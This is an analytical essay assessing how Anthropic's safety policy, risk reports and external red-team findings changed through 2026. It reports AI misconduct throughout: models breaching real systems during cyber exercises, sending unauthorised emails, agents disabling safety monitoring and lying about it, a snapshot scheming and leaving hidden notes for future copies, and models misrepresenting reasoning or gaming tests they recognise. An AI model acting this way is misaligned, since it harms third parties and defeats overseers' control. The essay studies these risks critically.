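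Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendations for the industry include security close to Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from the higher standard and could lower it if rivals did not match it, but now starts from the lower standard and goes higher if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

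Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it is about to cross the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no rival will do so soon, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Nine months later, on 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause did not cover development, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers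 infeasible and undesirable to stop. It shows that a company can act more cautiously than its written rule requires, so the tables are a poor guide to Anthropic's conduct.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had pushed for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that the old policy was badly designed. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and writes that their main aims were to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

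By Karnofsky's account, the policy worked best when its goals were difficult but achievable. To meet the ASL-3 standard, many teams at Anthropic had to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. He doubts they would have managed this without the policy. The next security level seemed out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to secure the models against states by then without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years.

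He also doubts that one company pausing alone would persuade others to act, because there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial. A company that paused in those circumstances might seem to be raising a false alarm.

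His most important point for acceptance drift is that people judging the models were under pressure. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but the academic work on normalization in AI lacked an insider's account like this of production pressure acting on threshold decisions.

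If he is right, loosening the written rule could make the judgement more honest. Anthropic's later decisions give this some support. In April 2026 it accepted that Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for misaligned models, which mainly required it to describe the risk and its monitoring. However, a company that made such concessions only when they required little of it would have done the same.

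The defence's weakness is that almost any demanding safety rule puts pressure on the people who apply it. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and given the decision to someone outside the company. Karnofsky welcomes external review, but version 3.0 requires it only when both a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public risk report has significant redactions.

### Williams and Freund's assessment

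Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing on the blog of the research group GovAI, said their first reaction was "rather negative" but became more positive as they studied the details. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old wording, doing so without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps attention from regulators. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else, whereas few people will react as strongly to a risk report. They gave this worry less weight because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the exception had always made the promise conditional.

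They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. If collective action is the real problem, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

On the positive side, Williams and Freund think it is better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise nobody will honour. If Anthropic had kept the old policy and used its exception, it would have had a reason to argue that it added little risk even when that was false. They value the risk reports because these cover some unreleased models and explain why the company decided to proceed. They also point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the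 cost was similar.

The case for honesty is persuasive about the pause, but it does not justify every loosening in version 3.0. Anthropic could have admitted that it would not pause alone and still kept the lower automated-research threshold, and required itself to report when a model crossed it.

The new transparency also depends heavily on Anthropic's own reporting, as the company acknowledges. The roadmap set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, which is an improvement on leaving ASL-4 undefined, but Anthropic carried out the comparison itself.

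### Learning, normalization and eight revisions

The timing of Anthropic's first five revisions is weak evidence that its standard was normalizing. If it were, revisions should follow competitive events, and each of the five did come within about five weeks after a rival's release: version 2.0 followed OpenAI's o1-preview, 2.1 followed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.2 followed OpenAI's o3, 3.0 followed OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and 3.1 followed OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But rivals release models so often that this pattern could easily arise by chance. If they released notable models at random, averaging two a month, all five revisions would come that soon after a release about 60% of the time.

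Anthropic often loosened requirements when they began to cause difficulty. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between tests. It also admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and dropped the buffer. It removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect against in the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model. It replaced the entry-level researcher threshold in the month it predicted that models might soon cross it.

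This pattern fits normalization, but a company that was learning might do the same. People often discover that a deadline is unworkable only when they try to meet it, and a six-month interval may well produce better tests. Anthropic's stated reasons help a little in telling the two explanations apart. It justified only three of the 13 loosenings in the first table by claiming that a danger was small (those on self-copying models, distillation and insiders). For most of the others, it cited practicality or competition.

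Anthropic's stated reasons may be incomplete. In its changelog, Anthropic justified the insider exclusion by the low risk. Karnofsky gives a reason the changelog omits, that stopping sophisticated technical employees from stealing a model would have been unrealistic in the time available. The two reasons could both be true.

The series is also too short to be strong evidence. In the first table, versions 2.0, 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4 each have more changes that loosen the policy than changes that tighten it, and no version has more that tighten it. If each of those four had been equally likely to loosen or tighten the policy overall, all four would loosen it one time in 16. Even a much longer series would show only the direction of change, not whether it came from learning or normalization, because either can loosen a rule.

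### Legal duties when a framework changes

Anthropic's account of its revisions has gaps. Anthropic provides a copy with the edits marked for version 2.2 and every version after 3.0, but lists none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest rewrites. The changelog entry for version 3.0 consists of two sentences and a link.

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers that make a material change to their published framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish a framework. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their framework, and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They may publish only a summary, so outsiders could see less than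 the regulator.

These duties may not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the document coded in the tables. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. It could therefore loosen the policy without changing the framework, and might have no legal duty to justify the change. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences, but it could remove that promise in a later revision. Anyone who continues the tables should code both documents.

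## How reports of model misbehaviour were judged

Anthropic's policy now requires a risk report every three to six months, and these reports are the closest thing to a safety case that the company publishes. In each one, Anthropic describes how its models have misbehaved, explains why it is willing to keep using them, and rates the overall risk. NASA's readiness reviews left the same kind of record for the O-rings. A change in judgement that never reached the written policy could still show up in the company's reasons for accepting each finding.

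"Sabotage risk" was Anthropic's initial name for the risk that a model, acting on its own, does something misaligned that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by quietly corrupting safety research. The definition excludes deliberate misuse by people.

### Four ratings in ten months

Anthropic (2025) wrote the first report, on Claude Opus 4, as a trial run. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and the sabotage section of its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month is built on the same claims. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and one other model.

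| Model and date | Misbehaviour | Disposition | Main reason for accepting it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, October 2025 | Misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts | Kept in use with existing monitoring | Too unreliable to carry out complex sabotage or hide it | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Risky actions without permission, some help with serious crimes | General release | No sign of lasting dangerous goals, and limited ability to plan in secret | Very low but not negligible |
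| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Working around obstacles, with rare concealment by earlier versions | Limited release and a promise of faster work on safeguards | The model was trying to finish its tasks | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Mythos 5, August 2026 | Attacks on real systems during cyber tests | Some training paused, monitoring extended | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Low |

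### What the first rating depended on

In the 2025 report, Anthropic named four things that kept the risk very low: the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. It added that weakening any one of them could raise the risk substantially. An outsider can check the later reports for changes in these four things.

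The limits on ability were the first to disappear. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. In one test it had to complete a harmful side task without getting caught, and when it reasoned in writing it could not avoid mentioning the side task. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that take a specialist hours. Anthropic also found that it had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. By April, Mythos Preview could do tasks that take a specialist hours or days.

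The argument from similarity also weakened. Anthropic reasons that if earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, warning signs would have appeared once many people were using them, so a new model of much the same kind is probably safe. Anthropic cautioned in the Opus 4.6 report that this argument could not justify every future model. It gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger advance over its predecessor than earlier models had been over theirs.

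Two of the four supports had clearly weakened by April, and the rating was still "very low", with a note that it was higher than before. Anthropic responds that its monitoring and its tests of model behaviour had improved. They may have improved enough, but Anthropic doesn't say how much better monitoring has to be to make up for a more capable model. Without a way to compare the two, it could claim that progress on one support offsets almost any loss of another.

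### Raising the rating

At least twice in 2026, Anthropic described its findings more severely than it would have if it had simply been growing more complacent. In April it called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but still rated the model riskier than its predecessors, because it was more capable and people let it work with less supervision. Anthropic also disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

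In the version published on 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later it narrowed this reassurance to a path to "significant improvement" on the kinds of misbehaviour it had already found in Mythos Preview. In August, after the disclosures about cyber evaluations, the rating rose to "low".

Readers have gained some reason to trust these reports more. Mowshowitz had accused Anthropic of gaslighting readers about automated research, and he was at first sceptical of the risk reports too. In *Anthropic Risk Report* he writes that he was wrong, because the company was revealing a lot that "it did not have to disclose", some of it alarming.

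But Anthropic kept using its models after each report, so the risk it accepted rose along with the rating. A franker rating therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic applied a stricter rule for accepting risk.

Nobody outside the company can say how large a step the move to "low" was. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability, so the estimated risk could have doubled or risen tenfold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or prove false, and a rating of "low" with no number attached is a good example of this problem.

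Anthropic also changed what it was rating. Its February report on Opus 4.6 considered eight routes to harm. Its April report on Mythos Preview considered six, leaving out sabotage inside other AI companies and inside governments because the model was not on general release. The Opus 4.6 report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the Mythos Preview report excluded "honest mistakes". But the Mythos Preview report was broader in the outcomes it covered, which were "significantly harmful" rather than "catastrophic". A chart of the ratings would need a note that those before and after April 2026 might not measure the same thing.

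### Attacks on real systems during cyber tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and it later found a fourth. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

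In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. In a later assessment, Anthropic instead attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The new verdict came partly from experiments. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single pieces of the evidence, without the history, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model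 had been during the incident.

This is the nearest thing in the public record to an anchor case. The same company judged the same transcripts twice, and its second judgement was harsher. The second group of analysts had experiments that the first did not, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure a change in judgement. But Anthropic has now written that it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". If it accepts an explanation on that basis for a later model, outsiders can compare the two decisions.

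Anthropic had already given the earlier explanation in a letter to Congress, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The letter is the subject of one of the criticisms by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic later walked back this position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

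Anthropic considers these incidents more severe than any behaviour in its earlier system cards, but not a new kind of misalignment. That may be right, but people could start to treat the new phrase "known failure mode" as a reason to proceed, as NASA did with "within experience base".

So far, Anthropic has not used the label that way. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it describes pausing part of its training, resuming most of it with a new monitoring system, and keeping some high-risk training environments closed until people had reviewed them. It also extended monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. By the definitions used for O-rings and drug batches, the disposition was a fix plus further investigation, and METR agreed to conduct an independent inquiry.

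### The incident from January

Anthropic did not find the fourth incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff noticed that set and found in it an attack from January 2026 by an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

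Anthropic already had the January transcript of that attack in its files when it rated Opus 4.6 in February, and when it cited its good experience with Opus 4.6 in support of Mythos Preview in April. The attack doesn't prove that the model had the lasting dangerous goals Anthropic was trying to rule out, and Anthropic found no sign of such goals in any of the incidents. But the argument from experience depends on people noticing serious warning signs, and in this case they took about seven months to notice.

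A count of incidents partly measures how hard someone has looked. A better search raised the number of known incidents from three to four, though the models had not changed. Anyone who charts incidents should also record the number of transcripts searched, just as a hospital should report surgical deaths alongside the number of operations.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project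 and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, so the attack could not be blamed on a configuration error. It also seems unlikely that the model attacked because it thought its target was imaginary. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

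Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Although this estimate is imprecise, a later model could be compared with it under the same conditions. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests, an obvious precaution that also means next year's results will come from a different test.

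Anthropic published its analysis of these transcripts on 23 October, about two months after it settled on the rating of "low". The August report therefore could not take the findings into account.

### Breaking restrictions to finish a task

Anthropic has given much the same explanation for misbehaviour by several models, which is that they were trying to complete their tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the finding that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails and aggressively acquired login credentials in internal trials. NDTV summarises Anthropic's explanation as being that the model was trying to complete its objective by any means possible, and that users could correct this with their instructions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote of misaligned actions "in service of completing difficult tasks". In the cyber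 incidents, it noted that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given".

This distinction has a sound basis, because a model with a secret goal of its own would be more dangerous and harder to correct than one that is too eager to finish its work. But the explanation cannot serve as a limit on what is acceptable, because it applies however much damage the model causes. It was used for unauthorised emails in February and for intrusions into real companies by the summer.

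The explanation also accounts for only part of what Anthropic found in Opus 4.6. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes a finding that in some computer-use tests the model knowingly supported, in small ways, efforts towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. In those tests the model failed to refuse a harmful user, a failure that eagerness to complete a task makes worse.

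Anthropic described its models' breaking of restrictions in more severe terms for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.6. In the Opus 4.6 card, it reported that the model took risky actions without asking permission, but concluded that "None of the issues we identified rise to concerning levels". For Mythos Preview, it called the tendency "undesirable" but did not think it significantly raised the risk of serious harm. After the cyber incidents, Anthropic built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 about 30%. Anthropic described Opus 5's rates of such behaviour as "concerning".

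The harsher wording suggests a stricter standard but doesn't establish one. The Opus 4.6 finding came from ordinary coding and computer work, while the Opus 5 result came from an exercise designed to provoke the behaviour. Anthropic also wrote the harsher words after it had released Opus 5, when they could no longer affect that decision. Neither "concerning levels" nor "concerning rates" is tied to a number. Anthropic could learn more by putting Opus 4.6 through the new exercise and asking the people who judged Opus 5 to judge both results without knowing which model produced which.

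### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can distort a test score badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model breaks a rule 20% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and 2% of the time when it recognises a test. If a fraction *a* of the test cases give themselves away, the measured rate is

2% × a + 20% × (1 − a)

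When a rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the measured rate roughly halves, from 18.2% to 9.2%, even though the model's behaviour in real situations hasn't changed. The same error can make a model seem to get worse. If a model breaks the rule 40% of the time when it recognises a test, because it reasons that nobody can get hurt, its measured rate would rise from 22% to 32%.

Anthropic has changed how it treats the problem as its models have become more aware of being tested. In the 2025 report, it argued that Opus 4 had only a limited ability to reason subtly about being tested. In a footnote, it mentioned "warning signs" in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals of evaluation awareness and repeated some of the behavioural tests. It also tried to estimate how often the model recognised a test without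 saying so. By August 2026, it listed as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". By November, the signs that cheema discussed were more common in Mythos 5.2 than in Mythos 5.1.

Within about a year, a concern raised in a footnote about other models became a standing weakness in the argument. Anthropic has been fairly open about this, but good behaviour in tests remains one of the main reasons for a low rating. The company has not said how common awareness of being tested would have to become before it stopped counting such results.

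In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5. When they did, they had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real situations. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. These results cannot show whether the training worked or the models became better at recognising tests.

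Monitoring during real use does not fully solve this either. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led them to conclude that the systems were simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

### METR's agreement, and its reasons

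METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk rating three times and agreed with it each time. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk was low and recommended that Anthropic track incidents. METR (2026) also accepted the rating for Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. Some of its confidence came from the weeks the public had already spent using the model, evidence no one could have had at the time of release.

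In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view of the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

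Both organisations rated the risk as low, but the difference in their reasons matters more than the shared conclusion. The rating might hold for the next model if the risk is low because training and safeguards work, but if it is low because the models are not yet capable enough, each stronger model weakens that reason, as happened with the limits on ability that Anthropic cited for Opus 4. A reader who recorded only the word "low" would miss that one of the organisations expects its reason to stop applying.

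METR's doubt about the methods also makes the rating weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a method gives a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who started at even odds should then be only 60% confident that the risk is low after reading that rating. These numbers are invented, but a "low" rating is weak evidence whenever the method would probably have produced it either way.

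Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Because the review depended on the company's own analysis, it had the same weakness as NASA's upper review tiers, though these reviewers did say that the analysis was not good enough.

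They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who tracks acceptance from published documents alone may therefore miss the findings that would change the trend they see.

### OpenAI's list of cases

OpenAI's record, by contrast, is a series of individual cases. In July 2026, one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the hack surprised officials, and that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI went on to publish the cases, which numbered 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

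On 20 October OpenAI added two more recent cases, which ABC News described in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The suggestion resembles Anthropic's view that its models were only trying to finish their tasks, but OpenAI's admission makes its account more careful than Anthropic's first reading of its own incidents in July.

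Unlike an overall rating, a list of cases records each finding separately, so a panel could judge any of them again a year later as an anchor case. A list also makes it harder to hide one bad result inside a reassuring summary. Painter (2026), METR's president, made a related point in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, telling senators that policymakers need facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems".

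The list doesn't say how many agent runs the nineteen cases came from. Nineteen cases in thousands of runs would mean something very different from nineteen in many millions. A list also depends on what the company notices and chooses to include. In its reports, Anthropic at least commits to an overall judgement that others can dispute.

Publication dates can also mislead. Most of the 19 cases happened in spring and early summer, but the public learned of them later, so a chart based on those dates would show a surge months after the behaviour. In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age reported that the government did not hear of it until September. A useful record would give at least three dates for each finding: when it happened, when someone noticed it, and when the company decided what to do.

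Comparing the two companies is harder still, since they search differently and publish different things. METR attempted a common measurement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during the same four weeks. If METR repeated that exercise with the same questions, a change in the answers would be easier to interpret than a change in any company's own wording.

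## What outside red teams reported and what developers did with it

Outside red teams test many models before release and give the developer their findings and sometimes advice. These findings help in tracking what developers accept because the people who report a problem are not the ones who decide whether to accept it. A reader can compare what the testers wrote with what the developer did next.

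### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against the intentions of the people who built or run it. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that the snapshot schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had encountered. It fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

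Anthropic printed this advice in the model's system card. It agreed that the increase in scheming was "highly concerning" and attributed most of it to the snapshot obeying harmful instructions too readily when they appeared in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Anthropic trained the model further and restored a dataset it had accidentally left out. It also pointed out that most of Apollo's tests included instructions to pursue a goal "at any cost" and artificial details such as toy company names.

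Apollo did not run its tests on the final model before release. Anthropic relied on its own tests of similar scenarios and concluded that the model was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". By comparison, a drug company that remixed a failed batch would have to repeat the test it had failed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called not hiring Apollo again "a strange choice", but thought companies that admit no risks at all were far worse.

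Apollo Research later tested the released model, and its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that scheming fell by about half in tests that gave the model a goal without stressing it, or no goal at all. When the prompt strongly stressed the goal, with phrases such as "Nothing else matters", there was no significant change. This fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation, because a fix for excessive obedience should have helped most in those tests. Anthropic could answer that it had trained the model to resist harmful instructions, while Apollo's prompts often set a harmless goal, such as promoting renewable energy. But even in the tests that didn't stress a goal, the released model schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models.

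Apollo also came to doubt its own advice. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards would be in place, and its tests could not distinguish the model's ability to scheme from its willingness to do so. It now calls the advice a "soft recommendation" and would rather have told Anthropic to investigate the cause and do more safety training before deployment. Anthropic did do more training and never released the snapshot that Apollo had warned about, so it did not simply overrule its testers. However, neither Apollo nor Anthropic had specified what rate of scheming would be low enough for deployment.

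### Outside testers after Opus 4

Apollo received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model within two weeks. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote and Anthropic published, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment and wrote that its work should not count as evidence either way.

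A list of testers doesn't show this kind of outcome. In a comparison of what three AI developers disclose, VentureBeat included Apollo among Anthropic's outside red teams, and a reader could easily assume that Apollo had checked the model and found it acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute did reach findings on Opus 4.6 and reported no cases of sabotaged safety research, but it had only three working days and warned that it had tested few scenarios.

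The cards for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no separate section for Apollo, although Anthropic leaves some testers unnamed. Anthropic reports that outside testers placed Mythos Preview in the middle of an attempt to compromise safety research. An early version continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its output misrepresented its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic was "disappointed" but considered this a fairly narrow weakness, since the model never began such an attempt unprompted.

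Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated vending machine businesses, found an earlier version of Mythos Preview much more aggressive than Opus 4.6. For example, the model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then threatened to cut off the supply. Anthropic wrote that it regretted being unable to give Andon the final model. As with Opus 4, Anthropic had to rely on its own tests to assess how the final model differed from the version outsiders had tested.

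### Seven releases and three broken series

System cards also report how often attackers succeed, which should be easier to track than advice. The table shows results from prompt injection tests on models that operate a computer through its screen, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The figures for May 2025 are 100% minus the share of attacks the model resisted. In later tests, an attacker made up to 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios.

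| System card | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success in 200 attempts | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | not reported | |
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | 29% | not reported | |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 0.71% | 28.6% | **Break:** new scenarios, and an attacker that adapts |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 7.1% | |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 78.6% | **Break:** stronger attacker, and more reasoning allowed |
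| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | |
| Apr 2026 | Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 21.4% | |
| Sep 2026 | Fable 5 | 2.50% | 42.9% | **Break:** an older model answers some requests |
| Sep 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 7.1% | |
| Sep 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 14.3% | |

In the middle column, only comparisons between results that fall between the same two breaks mean much. A single line through the whole column would show attacks almost disappearing, returning to their old level and disappearing again, but the rise in February came from the stronger attacker and isn't evidence about the models. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is large and seems real.

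If the number of attempts changes between evaluations, no formula can make the results comparable. If every attempt on Mythos Preview had an independent 0.43% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in about 58% of scenarios (1 − 0.9957²⁰⁰). The actual figure was 21%, presumably because most of the successes came from a few weak scenarios.

The effect of changing a test is clearest when the same model takes both versions.

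| Model and setting | First result | Second result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, computer use, successful attempts | 0.71% | 35.4% | Stronger attacker |
| Opus 4.6, web browsing, scenarios with a success in 10 attempts | 2.06% | 80.41% | Professionals developed new attacks against this model |
| Fable 5, coding, successful attempts | 9.70% | 86.87% | Stronger attacker |

Before the 9.70%, Fable 5 had a score of 0.41%, according to Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog citing the June card. The difference is partly because a filter in Fable 5 passes requests about hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8. By September, Anthropic was including Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's results, and they made up 99% of the answers in this test. But Digital Applied gives only 2.09% for Opus 4.8 in June, so something else about the test had probably changed too.

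Fable 5.1 also has the filter, which is meant to prevent misuse but made the product easier to hijack in the same coding test. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that the filter sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

The outside benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company, has also changed. In February, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 21.7% of cases when attackers had 100 attempts on 19 scenarios. In September, on a different benchmark with 37 scenarios and 15 attempts, the success rates were 6.5% for Fable 5, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Other developers' models did much worse, with rates mostly between 24% and 53%. The September results can be compared with each other but not with the Opus 4.6 result.

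Anthropic's test of deliberate misuse has changed less and provides the longest series of results without a known break. It asks a model to carry out 112 harmful computer tasks, such as unauthorised surveillance, and counts refusals. Anthropic confirms that the tasks stayed the same from July to September, and the April scores are consistent with a set of the same size. Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13%, Mythos Preview 6%, Mythos 5 14%, Opus 5 6% and Mythos 5.1 14%. These scores differ by at most eight percentage points, which is about the most that chance would usually produce between two equally good models, so there is no clear trend.

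### Reasons for changing the tests

Most of the changes had good reasons, and several made Anthropic's models look worse. Opus 4.5 had saturated the computer test, with a 0% attack success rate when allowed to reason at length. Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker and published some results from both versions, so readers can see how much the new attacker changed the results. It did the same for coding in September.

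In February, Anthropic and Gray Swan also corrected grading errors, and Anthropic dropped attacks in which the user is the attacker because it wanted to measure hijacking by third parties. In September, Anthropic corrected an error that had left extra reasoning on in runs labelled as having none. It also began requiring outside testers to leave its filters for dangerous content on, as a security measure. The results are now closer to what customers experience, but outsiders learn less about the model itself.

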